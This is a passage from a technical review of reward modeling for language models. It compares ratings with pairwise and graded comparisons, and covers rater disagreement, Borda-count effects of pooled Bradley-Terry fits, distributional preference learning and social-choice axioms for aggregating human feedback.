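The paper presents this as a sign that each format favours the reward model trained on it. The human results support this only for choices. With 553 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of up to 2 points, so the ratings-trained model's lead of 0.7 points in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. But the large advantage of training on choices did disappear when people evaluated with ratings. Whether a developer thought the type of training label was important would therefore have depended on the evaluation format.

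When GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge, each evaluation format favoured the reward model trained on labels in that format. This held even after the researchers converted the ratings into choices and trained both reward models with the same loss. The reward model trained on the original choices then won 47.3% to 45% when the judge made choices, and lost 42% to 46% when the judge gave ratings. This suggests that the difference came from the labels rather than the loss function. But GPT-3.5-Turbo had also supplied the training labels, so each reward model had learned to predict the judge that was scoring it. No reward model in the study was trained on human labels, and both the chatbot and the judge are early models.

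### Newer studies with model judges

Later research has mostly looked for the same conflict in language models used as judges. Bansal and colleagues had already tested GPT-4, and its ratings and choices disagreed on 50% of pairs. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports that a model can score one response lower than another but choose it when comparing the two directly.

Much of the disagreement between ratings and choices comes from pairs of similar quality and coarse scores. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), model judges rated each response ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most common one. Ties were widespread, and some judges gave averages between 7 and 8 even to responses that had lost a comparison. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored paired responses only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart out of 10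 on average. When asked to choose, the same models still picked winners, but they often changed their picks when asked again.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that close pairs account for much of the inconsistency in model judges, and that these pairs often matter least for recovering a ranking. If so, the inconsistency is less of a concern when ranking a few chatbots than in best-of-64 selection, where the reward model often has to separate several good responses of similar quality.

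*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) examined superficial features that model judges favor but that don't make a response better. These features changed the judges' pairwise preferences in about 35% of cases and their ratings in only 9%. This result is harder to attribute to noise than the earlier ones because the formats differ in a consistent direction, with choices much easier to sway. The same may not be true of people, since a model judge may be influenced by features that a person would ignore.

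### One preference, or one for each question?

One interpretation of these conflicts is that each rater has a single preference, which both formats measure imperfectly. Ratings miss small differences and can't separate responses that both get the top score, and choices between similar responses are partly random. Another is that people often have no settled ranking until someone asks for one, and then form it from whatever the question brings to mind. Psychologists call this a *constructed preference*. On this view, a rating and a choice can both accurately report what the rater thought at the time and still favor different responses.

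Most of what Bansal and colleagues found fits a single underlying preference measured with noise. Suppose every pair has one true winner and each format independently picks the wrong one 22% of the time. The two formats would then agree on the winner in 66% of cases, which matches the observed rate. An error rate of 22% is high for the combined judgement of three people, but the responses they compared were similar and came from one small model.

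The data can't rule out constructed preferences, though, because the study could not test whether reversals favored one kind of response. In their work on gambles, Lichtenstein and Slovic knew which bet was safe, so they could see that most of the reversals went one way. "Response 1" and "response 2" are arbitrary labels, so reversals between them will split about evenly whatever the cause, as they did here (7.8% and 6.4%).

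A better experiment would use pairs like the two Curie responses, where one is more accurate and the other more detailed. The same people would rate and choose, and would do each twice, because raters also contradict their own earlier ratings. If they switched winners between formats no more often than within one format, noise could explain the conflict. If they mostly rated the detailed response higher but chose the accurate one, the question must be changing how much weight they give to accuracy and detail. Having some people rate the responses one at a time and others rate them side by side would separate the effect of the scale from the effect of seeing both responses together.

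Even if ratings and choices disagreed in a consistent direction, we still wouldn't know whether one format distorts a preference that the other measures correctly. Hsee's experiment with the CD players suggests a test in which researchers give raters a verified list of facts before they read either response. If single ratings then matched the choices, that would mean the raters had lacked information rather than a settled preference, and that the choices were the better guide.

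Researchers could also show raters the conflict and ask which answer they stand by. Lichtenstein and Slovic did this with 11 students. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after the experimenter explained how he could exploit them. He could sell a student the long shot at the student's own high price, trade it for the safe bet, which the student preferred, and then buy the safe bet back at the student's lower price, leaving the student with less money and no bet. The last two students insisted that both answers reflected their true feelings, which is easiest to explain if their preferences were constructed. The nine who changed are harder to interpret, because people may abandon an answer under pressure even if they never had a preference behind it.

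The distinction matters for a reward model because more labels reduce noise but do not remove a consistent effect of how the question is asked. If choosing makes raters care more about accuracy, a million choices will produce a reward model that gives more weight to accuracy than one trained on a million ratings. Ratings are closer to how people use a chatbot, since users usually read one response at a time, and a developer might prefer them for that reason. But a user who reads only response B will get the wrong date and may be perfectly satisfied with it.

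## Graded comparisons, and training on ratings and choices together

A developer can collect more than a single choice or rating by asking raters how much better the preferred response is, or by asking them to both rate and compare the same two responses. Either option adds little work once a rater has read the responses, but the extra detail only helps if the training method uses it.

### Thresholds on the score difference

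The threshold model for ratings also works for graded comparisons, except that the thresholds now divide the difference between two latent scores. Call that difference Δ, so that Δ = r(x, A) − r(x, B). Seven possible answers, from "B is much better" through "about the same" to "A is much better", need six thresholds. If it makes no difference which response comes first, the thresholds form mirrored pairs: −t₃, −t₂, −t₁, t₁, t₂ and t₃. With logistic noise,

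P(A much better) = 1 − σ(t₃ − Δ)

P(A moderately better) = σ(t₃ − Δ) − σ(t₂ − Δ)

P(A slightly better) = σ(t₂ − Δ) − σ(t₁ − Δ)

P(about the same) = σ(t₁ − Δ) − σ(−t₁ − Δ)

Replacing Δ with −Δ in the first three lines gives the probabilities for B. With thresholds of 0.3, 1.2 and 2.5, the formulas give these results.

| Score difference | B better (any grade) | About the same | A slightly better | A moderately better | A much better |
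|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.4% | 11.8% | 21.8% | 26.8% | 18.2% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 2.7% | 7.9% | 23.6% | 62.2% |

With a single threshold at zero, this model is the Bradley-Terry model, and with two thresholds, −t₁ and t₁, it is the Rao-Kupper model of ties. The advantage of more thresholds is clearest when raters agree. If all 100 raters choose A, their choices alone put no upper limit on A's lead. If most of them also call A only slightly better, a finite lead fits best.

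### Margins, weights and soft labels

Earlier projects used the grades by adjusting the Bradley-Terry loss by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues describe three such adjustments.

Margin: −log σ(Δ − m)

Scaled: −m · log σ(Δ)

Soft label: −p · log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) · log σ(−Δ)

Here Δ is the chosen response's lead, and the margin m or soft label p depends on the grade. Meta's researchers introduced the margin version for their Llama 2 models and tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four grades, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". Soft labels for the same grades might be 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65.

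These losses can push the scores in opposite directions. Suppose the reward model scores A 3 points higher than B, and a rater calls A slightly better.

| Loss | Effect on A's lead | Strength of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Widens it | 0.05 |
| Margin of 1 | Widens it | 0.12 |
| Soft label of 0.75 | Narrows it | 0.20 |
| Thresholds of 0.3, 1.2 and 2.5 | Narrows it | 0.80 |

The margin loss widens a lead that is already too big because it uses the lower limit of each grade and ignores the upper one. In the threshold model, the probability that A is *at least* slightly better is σ(Δ − t₁), and the negative logarithm of this probability is the margin loss with t₁ as the margin. Without the upper limit, a smaller margin always lowers the loss, so training could never settle on a value and developers have to set the margins by hand.

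The scaled loss, which Wang and colleagues introduced in HelpSteer2-Preference, has the same effect as repeating a pair m times in the data, so stronger preferences count for more. If 70 raters call A slightly better (m = 1) and 30 call B much better (m = 3), B gets the higher score because its 30 labels count as 90 against A's 70. Whether that is desirable depends partly on whether "much better" means the same thing to different raters, which a later section discusses.

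### Do learned thresholds give better reward models?

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, starting from three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tested the reward models on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two collections of response pairs with known winners. The threshold model with mirrored thresholds had the highest score in seven of the twelve combinations of dataset, starting model and benchmark. It averaged 71.1% across all twelve, compared with 69.4% for the scaled loss, 69.1% for margins and 66.8% for soft labels.

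That is a modest gain, and the researchers ran each setting with only one random seed. In a robustness test, they moved between 25% and 100% of the HelpSteer2 training labels one grade up or down at random. The RewardBench average, 84.3% with clean labels, ranged from 80.8% to 84.6%, and was highest when they moved every label. Differences of two or three points may therefore mean little.

They interpret this test as showing that learned thresholds absorb the errors of raters who consistently over- or understate their preferences. But a rater like that moves every label in the same direction, while the test moved labels in either direction at random. Moving a label by one grade also never turns a win for A into a win for B. It is equally plausible that results on these benchmarks hardly depend on exact grades, since the benchmarks only check whether the reward model picks the right winner.

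A better test of the grades is whether the reward model can predict them. On 448 unseen HelpSteer2 pairs, the threshold model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The researchers also fitted thresholds to reward models already trained with the other three losses. The margin-loss model did best of these, with 16.1% exactly right and 48.7% within one grade, although the soft-label model came within two grades more often. The researchers conclude that thresholds have to be learned together with the scores. However, if the test pairs resemble the rest of HelpSteer2, always predicting "about the same" would be right for about 22% of pairs and within one grade for about 55%. The comparison models did worse than that, so their thresholds were probably fitted badly.

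HelpSteer2's raters had to pick a winner, so its "about the same" labels, scored 0, are rounded averages of raters who disagreed, for example −1, −1 and 1. Wang and colleagues dropped these pairs from their training data, but the number of examples that Afsharrad and colleagues report implies that they kept them. Their model therefore treats a split between raters as if everyone had found the responses equal.

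In one further comparison on RewardBench, plain Bradley-Terry made 433 errors and the threshold model made 282. In those errors, the worse response scored higher by an average of 3.83 points under Bradley-Terry and 0.50 under the threshold model. The researchers see this smaller gap as a sign that the threshold model is less confident in its mistakes. But a point may mean different things in the two models, because the researchers penalised large thresholds, which also keeps the threshold model's scores small, and Bradley-Terry has no thresholds to penalise. Without the penalty, a threshold model that sorts every training pair correctly could keep lowering its loss by stretching all its scores and thresholds. The error counts don't depend on the size of a point, but they come from a single pair of models.

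### A label between 0 and 1

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* offers a theoretical justification for soft labels. It turns each answer into a number Z between 0 and 1, such as 1 for "A is better", 0.5 for "the same" and 0 for "B is better", and uses Z as p in the soft-label loss. Its guarantee needs one condition, which is that for every pair,

average of Z = share of the population that prefers A

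Suppose 80% of people prefer A. With three possible answers, the condition holds if 60% of raters answer "better" and 40% answer "the same", because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. When the condition holds, coarse and fine labels have the same expected loss, so with unlimited data they would train the same reward model. The paper proves that with limited data, labels with any number of grades are at least as good as binary ones by Rademacher complexity, one standard measure of how easily a set of models can fit random noise.

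Binary labels satisfy the condition if raters are a random sample of the population. Graded labels need more than random sampling, because how strongly one person prefers A is different from how many people prefer it. If everyone finds A slightly better and "slightly better" counts as 0.75, the average label is 0.75 even though 100% of people prefer A. The paper's solution is to tell raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. This makes the numbers consistent, but raters then have to predict other people's preferences instead of reporting their own.

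The experiments used simulated labels, so they don't test whether people can do this. The researchers took pairs from Skywork, a dataset of about 80,000 comparisons, and used a strong reward model to set the share of raters who would prefer each response. They then drew labels at random so that the condition held exactly, and trained two small models on these labels. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over five runs.

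| Labels | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Gemma 2 (2B) |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a middle option. All four kinds of label gave results within about half a point of each other on new pairs from the training dataset, so finer labels mainly helped on unfamiliar material.

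In a second experiment, the researchers kept the number of pairs fixed and made 25%, 50% or 75% of them ties. This raised accuracy on pairs from the same dataset by 0.4 to 1.7 points. On RewardBench, results ranged from 1.2 points worse to 1.7 points better than with no ties. When every pair was a tie, the models learned nothing useful, because giving every response the same score fits such data perfectly.

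### What datasets record and what training keeps

HelpSteer3 (2025) uses labels from −3 to 3, as HelpSteer2-Preference did. Afsharrad and colleagues write that datasets increasingly record the strength of a preference, but both examples they cite are HelpSteer projects. Skywork records only the winner, while *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) also allowed ties.

Teams that record grades don't always train on them. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, the Llama 3 team asked raters for four grades, then treated the top two as the same and discarded every pair with a lower grade. This removes many unreliable labels, but also the close pairs that a reward model needs to learn fine distinctions.

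### The same raters, both formats

HelpSteer2-Preference lets researchers compare training on ratings with training on comparisons of the same responses. Its raters first rated each of two responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and four other qualities, then compared the two on a graded scale.

Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between the graded comparison and the difference in helpfulness ratings, and 93.4% of strong preferences went with a rating difference of 3 or 4 points. Bansal and colleagues found much weaker agreement, but the procedures differed. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the same people rated and compared the responses with both in view, and the researchers averaged the labels after removing outliers. Raters who had just given one response a 5 and the other a 2 would also find it awkward to choose the second. The correlation therefore doesn't show that ratings and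 choices collected separately would agree this well.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B on each kind of label. They also combined the two by training the finished ratings model further on the comparisons.

| Training data | Loss | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | Squared error | 93.0 |
| Comparisons | Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Comparisons | Margin | 91.5 |
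| Comparisons | Scaled | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons | Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons | Margin | 93.0 |
| Ratings, then comparisons | Scaled | 93.7 |

With 2,985 test pairs, each score has a standard error of roughly half a point, so the 0.3-point difference between ratings and the best comparison model is too small to be meaningful. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels. In support of this, they got disappointing early results when they converted the ratings into choices and trained on those, perhaps because the conversion discards part of the label.

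The case for combining the formats is somewhat stronger. Starting from the ratings model raised the score by 1.0 to 1.5 points with all three losses, but only the scaled loss improved on the ratings model itself, by 0.7 points. The researchers think the two kinds of label contain complementary information. They also mention that an untrained reward model has a high loss at first, so a better starting point may explain part of the gain.

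A final step, called ExPO, exaggerated the change in weights from the ratings model to the combined one and raised the score to 94.1. Wang and colleagues chose the amount of exaggeration after trying 28 values, and that search alone could produce a gain of 0.4 points. With this score, the model ranked first among more than 140 on the RewardBench leaderboard on 1 October 2024.

The combined model also lost the main advantage of ratings, which is that a developer can use the scores to filter data by absolute quality. The ratings model's scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, but the final combined model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. Training on the comparisons depends only on score differences, so it did not keep the scores on the original scale.

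The grades also made little difference when Wang and colleagues skipped the reward model and trained the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation. On Arena Hard, which GPT-4-Turbo judges, the models scored 52.8 with the ordinary loss, 52.6 with margins and 52.9 with scaling. The 95% intervals extend nearly three points either way.

### A rating as a comparison with an imaginary response

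Training on one format after the other loses the rating scale, but a model can also fit both at once. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, propose a model called SCoRa that treats a rating as a comparison between the response and an imaginary one, whose latent score u₀ the model learns along with the others. For a comparison with answer c and a rating with answer t,

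P(c) is proportional to f(c) · exp[c(u_A − u_B)]

P(t) is proportional to g(t) · exp[t(u_A − u₀)]

The functions f and g determine how common each answer is when the two scores are equal, and the researchers choose them in advance. The answers can be binary, graded or continuous. A positive t means the response is better than the imaginary one.

If both formats are binary, both formulas reduce to the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose A has a score of 1.5, B a score of 0.5 and the imaginary response a score of 1. On the usual Bradley-Terry scale, raters would approve of A 62% of the time and of B 38% of the time, and they would choose A over B 73% of the time. Approvals and choices both help to estimate the same scores.

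The imaginary response also solves the problem of disconnected comparisons. In the graph of comparisons, it is an extra dot with a line to every rated response, so it connects a rated poem to a rated program even if nobody would compare the two directly.

Fageot and colleagues used simulated answers about 100 items to test when it is worth collecting both ratings and comparisons. When a comparison cost the same as a rating and every item mattered equally, the division of the budget made almost no difference, although comparisons alone did slightly better. The mixture did best when they changed several conditions together. They gave far more weight to the items with the highest true scores, drew the true scores from a distribution in which a few items stand far above the rest, and made a comparison cost as much as three or eight ratings. They also spent the first part of the budget on ratings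 and used the results to focus the comparisons on promising items.

In these conditions, cheap ratings quickly rule out the poor items but are bad at ordering the best ones, because any item far above the imaginary response gets top ratings almost every time. Comparing the best items with each other separates them. In the most striking case, where the model also knew which of five groups each item belonged to, the accuracy measure (a correlation with a maximum of 1) rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with both, even when only 10% of the budget went to the less-used format.

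That case used a budget equal to 1,000 ratings per item, which no labelling project could collect. Fageot and colleagues call it unrealistic to collect even several independent ratings of one item from the same person. The accuracy measure is also extreme. It weights each item by the exponential of its true score, and with scores this spread out, the best item usually leads the second by more than 10 points and so counts more than 20,000 times as much. The comparison-only budget also used random pairs, because it had no first stage to guide the selection. Part of the mixture's advantage may come from choosing pairs well, which a developer could also do using earlier comparisons.

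For chatbot responses, by contrast, a comparison takes about as much work as two ratings, because the rater has to read both responses. Best-of-N selection still resembles the favourable setting, because only the top few responses matter. A developer could have raters score many responses and then compare the highest-scoring ones.

All these simulations give every rater the same imaginary response. For ratings with equally spaced categories, SCoRa has the same form as the Rasch model that Sachdeva and Boudol used, except that their model estimates a separate severity for each rater where SCoRa uses u₀. Suppose a strict rater's severity is 1.7 and a lenient rater's is 0. The strict rater approves of a response with a score of 1 about 33% of the time, and the lenient rater about 73% of the time. With one u₀ for everyone, SCoRa can explain that gap only by chance or by differences in the responses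 they rated. If strict raters handled the programs and lenient raters the poems, the programs' scores would be too low relative to the poems', and comparisons within each group could not reveal the error.

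## What a single shared score assumes about the raters

Strict and lenient raters may agree completely about which responses are better and differ only in how high they score responses overall. Raters can also differ in what they judge, which response they prefer and how consistently they choose. RLHF presumes that one model can represent the preferences of many users, which Lambert and colleagues list among its unproven presumptions. That presumption consists of several assumptions, and each answer format depends on a different set of them.

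### Five things raters may need to share

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what it thinks of a poem. Response A is blunt, B is tactful, and C is so gentle that it hardly criticises the poem. A single set of scores for these responses can require raters to share any of the following.

- The criterion: raters judge the same quality. If one takes "better" to mean more accurate and another takes it to mean kinder, they are answering different questions.
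- The order: raters rank the responses the same way. Two raters can both judge helpfulness and still disagree about whether bluntness helps a beginner.
- The noise level: raters are equally consistent, so a given difference in quality produces the same split of choices from each of them.
- The zero: raters agree on how good a response must be to count as acceptable.
- The spacing: each step between categories covers the same distance for every rater.

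| What raters must share | Pairwise choice | Graded comparison | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noise level | For distances, and sometimes for the order | Same | Same |
| Zero | No | No | Yes |
| Spacing | No | Yes, for the grades | Yes |

Comparisons remove the need for a common zero because both responses meet the same rater. Let rater i's impression of a response be u(y) + b_i plus noise, where b_i is her personal leniency. When she compares A with B, the difference is

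[u(A) + b_i] − [u(B) + b_i] = u(A) − u(B)

and her leniency disappears. In a rating, b_i stays in the answer and benefits whichever responses she happens to see.

Pairwise choices correct for strict and lenient raters, but not for raters who want different things. If each rater i has her own scores, u_i(A) and u_i(B), the difference u_i(A) − u_i(B) may be positive for one rater and negative for another, and there is no common term to cancel. A bias towards one kind of response also remains. If a rater adds half a point to any response with bullet points, and only A has them, A keeps that half point in every comparison she makes with B.

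Graded comparisons also cancel differences in leniency, but they add a new way for raters to differ, because one rater may choose "much better" where another with the same opinion would choose "slightly better". Under the scaled loss from HelpSteer2-Preference, a minority can outweigh the majority by choosing stronger labels.

### Unequal noise and strength

A rater's scale can be stretched as well as shifted. If rater i's score differences are s_i times those given by the shared score u, she chooses A over B with probability σ(s_i[u(A) − u(B)]). A large s_i may mean that she sees big differences between responses or that she is very consistent. We can't tell which from her choices, so strength of preference and noise level are a single quantity in this model.

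When every rater judges every pair equally often, unequal noise preserves the order of the scores but distorts the distances between them. Suppose s_i is 2 for half the raters and 0.5 for the rest. Their pooled choices make a true difference of 1 look like 1.11 and a true difference of 3 look like 2.28, so a gap three times as large appears only about twice as large.

The fitted ranking can be wrong if careful and careless raters judge different pairs. Suppose A, B and C have true scores of 1.5, 1 and 0. The careless raters compare A with C and choose A 68% of the time, while the careful ones compare B with C and choose B 88% of the time. The Bradley-Terry fit gives A a score of 0.75 and B a score of 2, relative to C, so B ranks above A even though every rater's impressions favour A on average.

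Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, allow for unequal strength when they train a language model directly on choices. Their loss averages the choice probability over a distribution of strengths, which training estimates along with the model:

loss = −log E_β[σ(βΔ)]

Here Δ is the chosen response's lead, β is the strength, and E_β is the average over β. They report a gain of 11.2 points in aggregate performance for one small model, Pythia-2.8B. On PRISM, whose raters have varied backgrounds, the method also raised the average margin between preferred and rejected responses when each demographic group was weighted equally. This result is weaker evidence, because the margin is a difference in log probabilities and can grow without the model matching any more of the raters' choices.

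The method also assumes that all raters prefer the same response in each pair. Since β is always positive, σ(βΔ) is above one half whenever Δ is positive. A rater with β near zero chooses almost at random, but no positive β describes a rater who reliably prefers the lower-scored response.

### What the pooled fit learns when raters disagree

Let P(y, z) be the share of raters who choose response y over response z. If all pairs come up equally often, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when, for every response y,

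Σ_z σ[r(y) − r(z)] = Σ_z P(y, z)

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for y against all its rivals, and the right side is its actual number of wins. Adding one half to both sides, for an imaginary comparison of y with itself, makes the left side the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. A response with more wins must therefore have a higher score.

The pooled fit therefore ranks responses by their average win rate, a voting rule called the *Borda count*. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Zermelo, but he and most later writers assumed that the choices came from a Bradley-Terry model. The result holds without that assumption, no matter why the raters disagree.

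Now suppose that no rater makes mistakes, and that 60% of them rank the replies to the poet in the order A, B, C, while the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Chosen over A | Chosen over B | Chosen over C | Summed wins | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (blunt) | | 60% | 60% | 1.2 | 0 |
| B (tactful) | 40% | | 100% | 1.4 | 0.31 |
| C (very gentle) | 40% | 0% | | 0.4 | −1.24 |

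A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, but B gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to C. The fitted model predicts that 42% of raters would choose A over B, but 60% do. Thurstone warned about this kind of split group, and more data would not bring the prediction closer to 60%.

B is a defensible winner. It is everyone's first or second choice, while A comes last for 40% of raters, and a developer might well want the tactful reply. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability, with the usual criticism that it rewards bland responses over distinctive ones.

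B leads only because C is included. If C is removed, the only comparison left is between A and B, which A wins by 60 to 40. A then leads by 0.41, even though no rater has changed her mind about A or B.

In a real project, the language model that writes the responses determines how often C appears. If comparisons pair random samples from that model, and comparisons between near-identical responses split evenly, B wins whenever replies like C make up more than 20% of the samples. A model that tends to flatter will produce many such replies, and each one adds to B's wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction, proposed by Procaccia and others, that gives less weight to responses with many near-copies. It removes much of the effect of repetition, but someone still has to decide which responses count as similar.

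### Majority labels and uneven comparisons

Some projects collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. With enough raters per pair, the fit then ranks responses by how many other responses they beat, which is known as the Copeland rule. In the poem example, A ranks first because it beats both of the others.

A few raters per pair may not be enough to put A ahead of B. If three random raters judge each pair, the majority prefers A to B 64.8% of the time, and A to C equally often. B then leads A in summed wins by 1.35 to 1.30. With five raters, the majority prefers A 68.3% of the time in each of those pairs and A leads by 1.37 to 1.32, so the winner depends on how many labels are bought for each pair.

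The frequency of each comparison matters as well. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the expected Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of

average of KL(P(y, z) ‖ σ[r(y) − r(z)])

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly one probability approximates another. The average gives each pair a weight equal to how often it appears in the data. If a single set of scores can reproduce all the choice shares, the weights don't affect the answer in the limit of unlimited data. If none can, the fit sacrifices accuracy on rare pairs to do better on common ones. With the poem replies, A takes the lead once raters compare A with B more than twice as often as they make each of the other comparisons.

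Pukdee and colleagues also find that data always fit Bradley-Terry when the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently for each prompt. The poem data do not meet this condition, because knowing that a rater rejected B rules out C as the response she chose. Pairs in which someone edited the rejected response to make the chosen one may not meet it either.

A simulation compared reward models trained on data that fitted Bradley-Terry with reward models trained on data that didn't. With 131,072 labels, the average error in predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the data fitted and 6.6 when it didn't. Both sets of models were converging on the same scores, so the problem could not be detected from the scores alone.

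### Hidden context

Disagreement between raters is one case of *hidden context*, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines as anything that affects the labels but is not part of the reward model's input. The rater's identity, her instructions and her mood that day are all hidden context.

One example is a company whose chatbot helps school students apply to college. The company asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This saves most users a little time, but low-income students may lose their chance of affording college.

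Choices record how many people prefer each response but not how strongly. Suppose the 60% who like blunt feedback value A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, while the others value B at 2, C at 1 and A at 0. The average values are 6 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. A has the highest average and a majority prefers it to each of the others, yet the pooled fit ranks B first. If the 40% valued B at 20 instead of 2, everyone's choices would stay the same, but B would have the highest average, at 8.6.

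Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options by their average value across raters from choices alone. A model trained to minimise squared error on ratings does recover the averages, but only if the ratings are true values on a scale that all raters share. Choices don't require raters to share a zero or spacing because they leave out how strongly each rater prefers an option, but calculating the averages requires that information.

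Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of scores instead of one number. In the simpler version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation d for each response, and the loss when a rater chooses A over B is

−log Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(d_A² + d_B²)]

This is Thurstone's law with unequal spreads and no correlation. A second version spreads the probability over a fixed set of score levels.

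They tested both on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half the pairs on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. When the halves are combined, the criterion differs between pairs in a known way, but the reward model's input doesn't include which criterion was used. They then used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

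| Reward model | Labels | Prefers harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Score levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

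The cautious versions score each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution, so they penalise answers that some raters might strongly dislike. Without that step, the distributional models preferred the harmful answer more often than the standard model did. The benefit comes from scoring cautiously, which the distributions make possible.

The distributions also help to detect the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between responses and how much from the spread around each response. In the simpler version, differences between responses account for 89% of the variation with helpfulness labels, 77% with harmlessness labels and 53% with both. In the second version, the shares are 63%, 53% and 41%. Both versions give the lowest share when the labels are combined. The shares are useful only for comparisons within a version,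 because 53% is the result for combined labels in the simpler version and for harmlessness labels alone in the second.

A wide spread could still come from either one rater who keeps changing her mind or two groups with firm, opposite views. Responding to disagreement with caution suits harmful answers, where one strong objection should arguably count for more than several mild approvals, but it isn't always right. Most users dislike being told about the Pell Grant, so a rule that avoids whatever some people dislike could easily remove that information again.

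### Axioms for combining preferences

Researchers can also judge pooling with social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision. They state axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable method should meet, and check whether a given method meets them. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two such axioms to reward models.

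*Pareto optimality* requires that if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the reward model to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority of raters on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can produce it.

The pooled fit in the poem example fails the majority condition, since the majority ranking is A, B, C and the fit gives B, A, C. Whether this is a fault depends on whether one wants majority rule or compromise. Overruling a unanimous preference is much harder to defend. The Borda count never does this, because if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred one also beats every third response at least as often as the other does.

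A reward model can still do it, because it cannot set each response's score independently. Ge and colleagues study linear reward models, which multiply each feature of a response by a learned weight and add the results. They prove that training with the Bradley-Terry loss, or almost any other convex loss, can violate both conditions. A small version of their construction has four responses with two features each. The features have weights of 1 and 2 for 60% of raters, and −1 and 0 for the rest.

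| Response | Features | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 2, 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.501 |
| F | 1, 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.322 |
| G | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H | −0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.0004 |

Everyone prefers H to G, but H gets the lower score. The fitted weights are about 0.18 and 0.14, and they mainly reflect the comparisons that involve E and F, where the features differ a lot. Those weights put H below G, and changing them to correct the order would worsen the fit on the other pairs more than it would improve the fit on this one.

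The example also shows that the outcome may matter little. G and H are almost identical, no rater cares much which one wins, and their scores differ by 0.0004. The published proof also relies on near-copies. It contains an incorrect value, but *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) confirms that the result holds with the correct value.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that a response that every rater prefers can still score lower than the alternative, even when the reward is a more flexible function, either a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network. For linear rewards, they restore Pareto optimality under idealised conditions, where the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the distance between the two responses is the same in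 every pair. The majority condition can fail even then. The proofs also don't cover reward models that learn their features during training, as large ones usually do.

Ge and colleagues propose a different rule. It starts from the responses that win the most majority contests and builds the best ranking that a linear model can produce without overruling a unanimous preference. The rule meets both conditions if a linear model could produce each rater's own ranking. It also depends on which response the majority prefers in each pair, which is hard to estimate from datasets with one label per pair.

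Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption about raters' rankings. They let each response's score depart from the linear formula and look for the smallest departures that satisfy the axioms. Those departures exist only for responses in the training data, so they also adjust the linear part to violate the axioms as rarely as possible by itself. On a dataset with separate labels for each rater, this produced 16% fewer violations than a linear Bradley-Terry model, so most of them remained.

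### When disagreement is mostly noise

These failures arise only when raters want different things. If one summary is accurate and another invents facts, nearly everyone will prefer the accurate one, and the few who don't have probably misread something. Pooling then averages out the mistakes, as its defenders claim.

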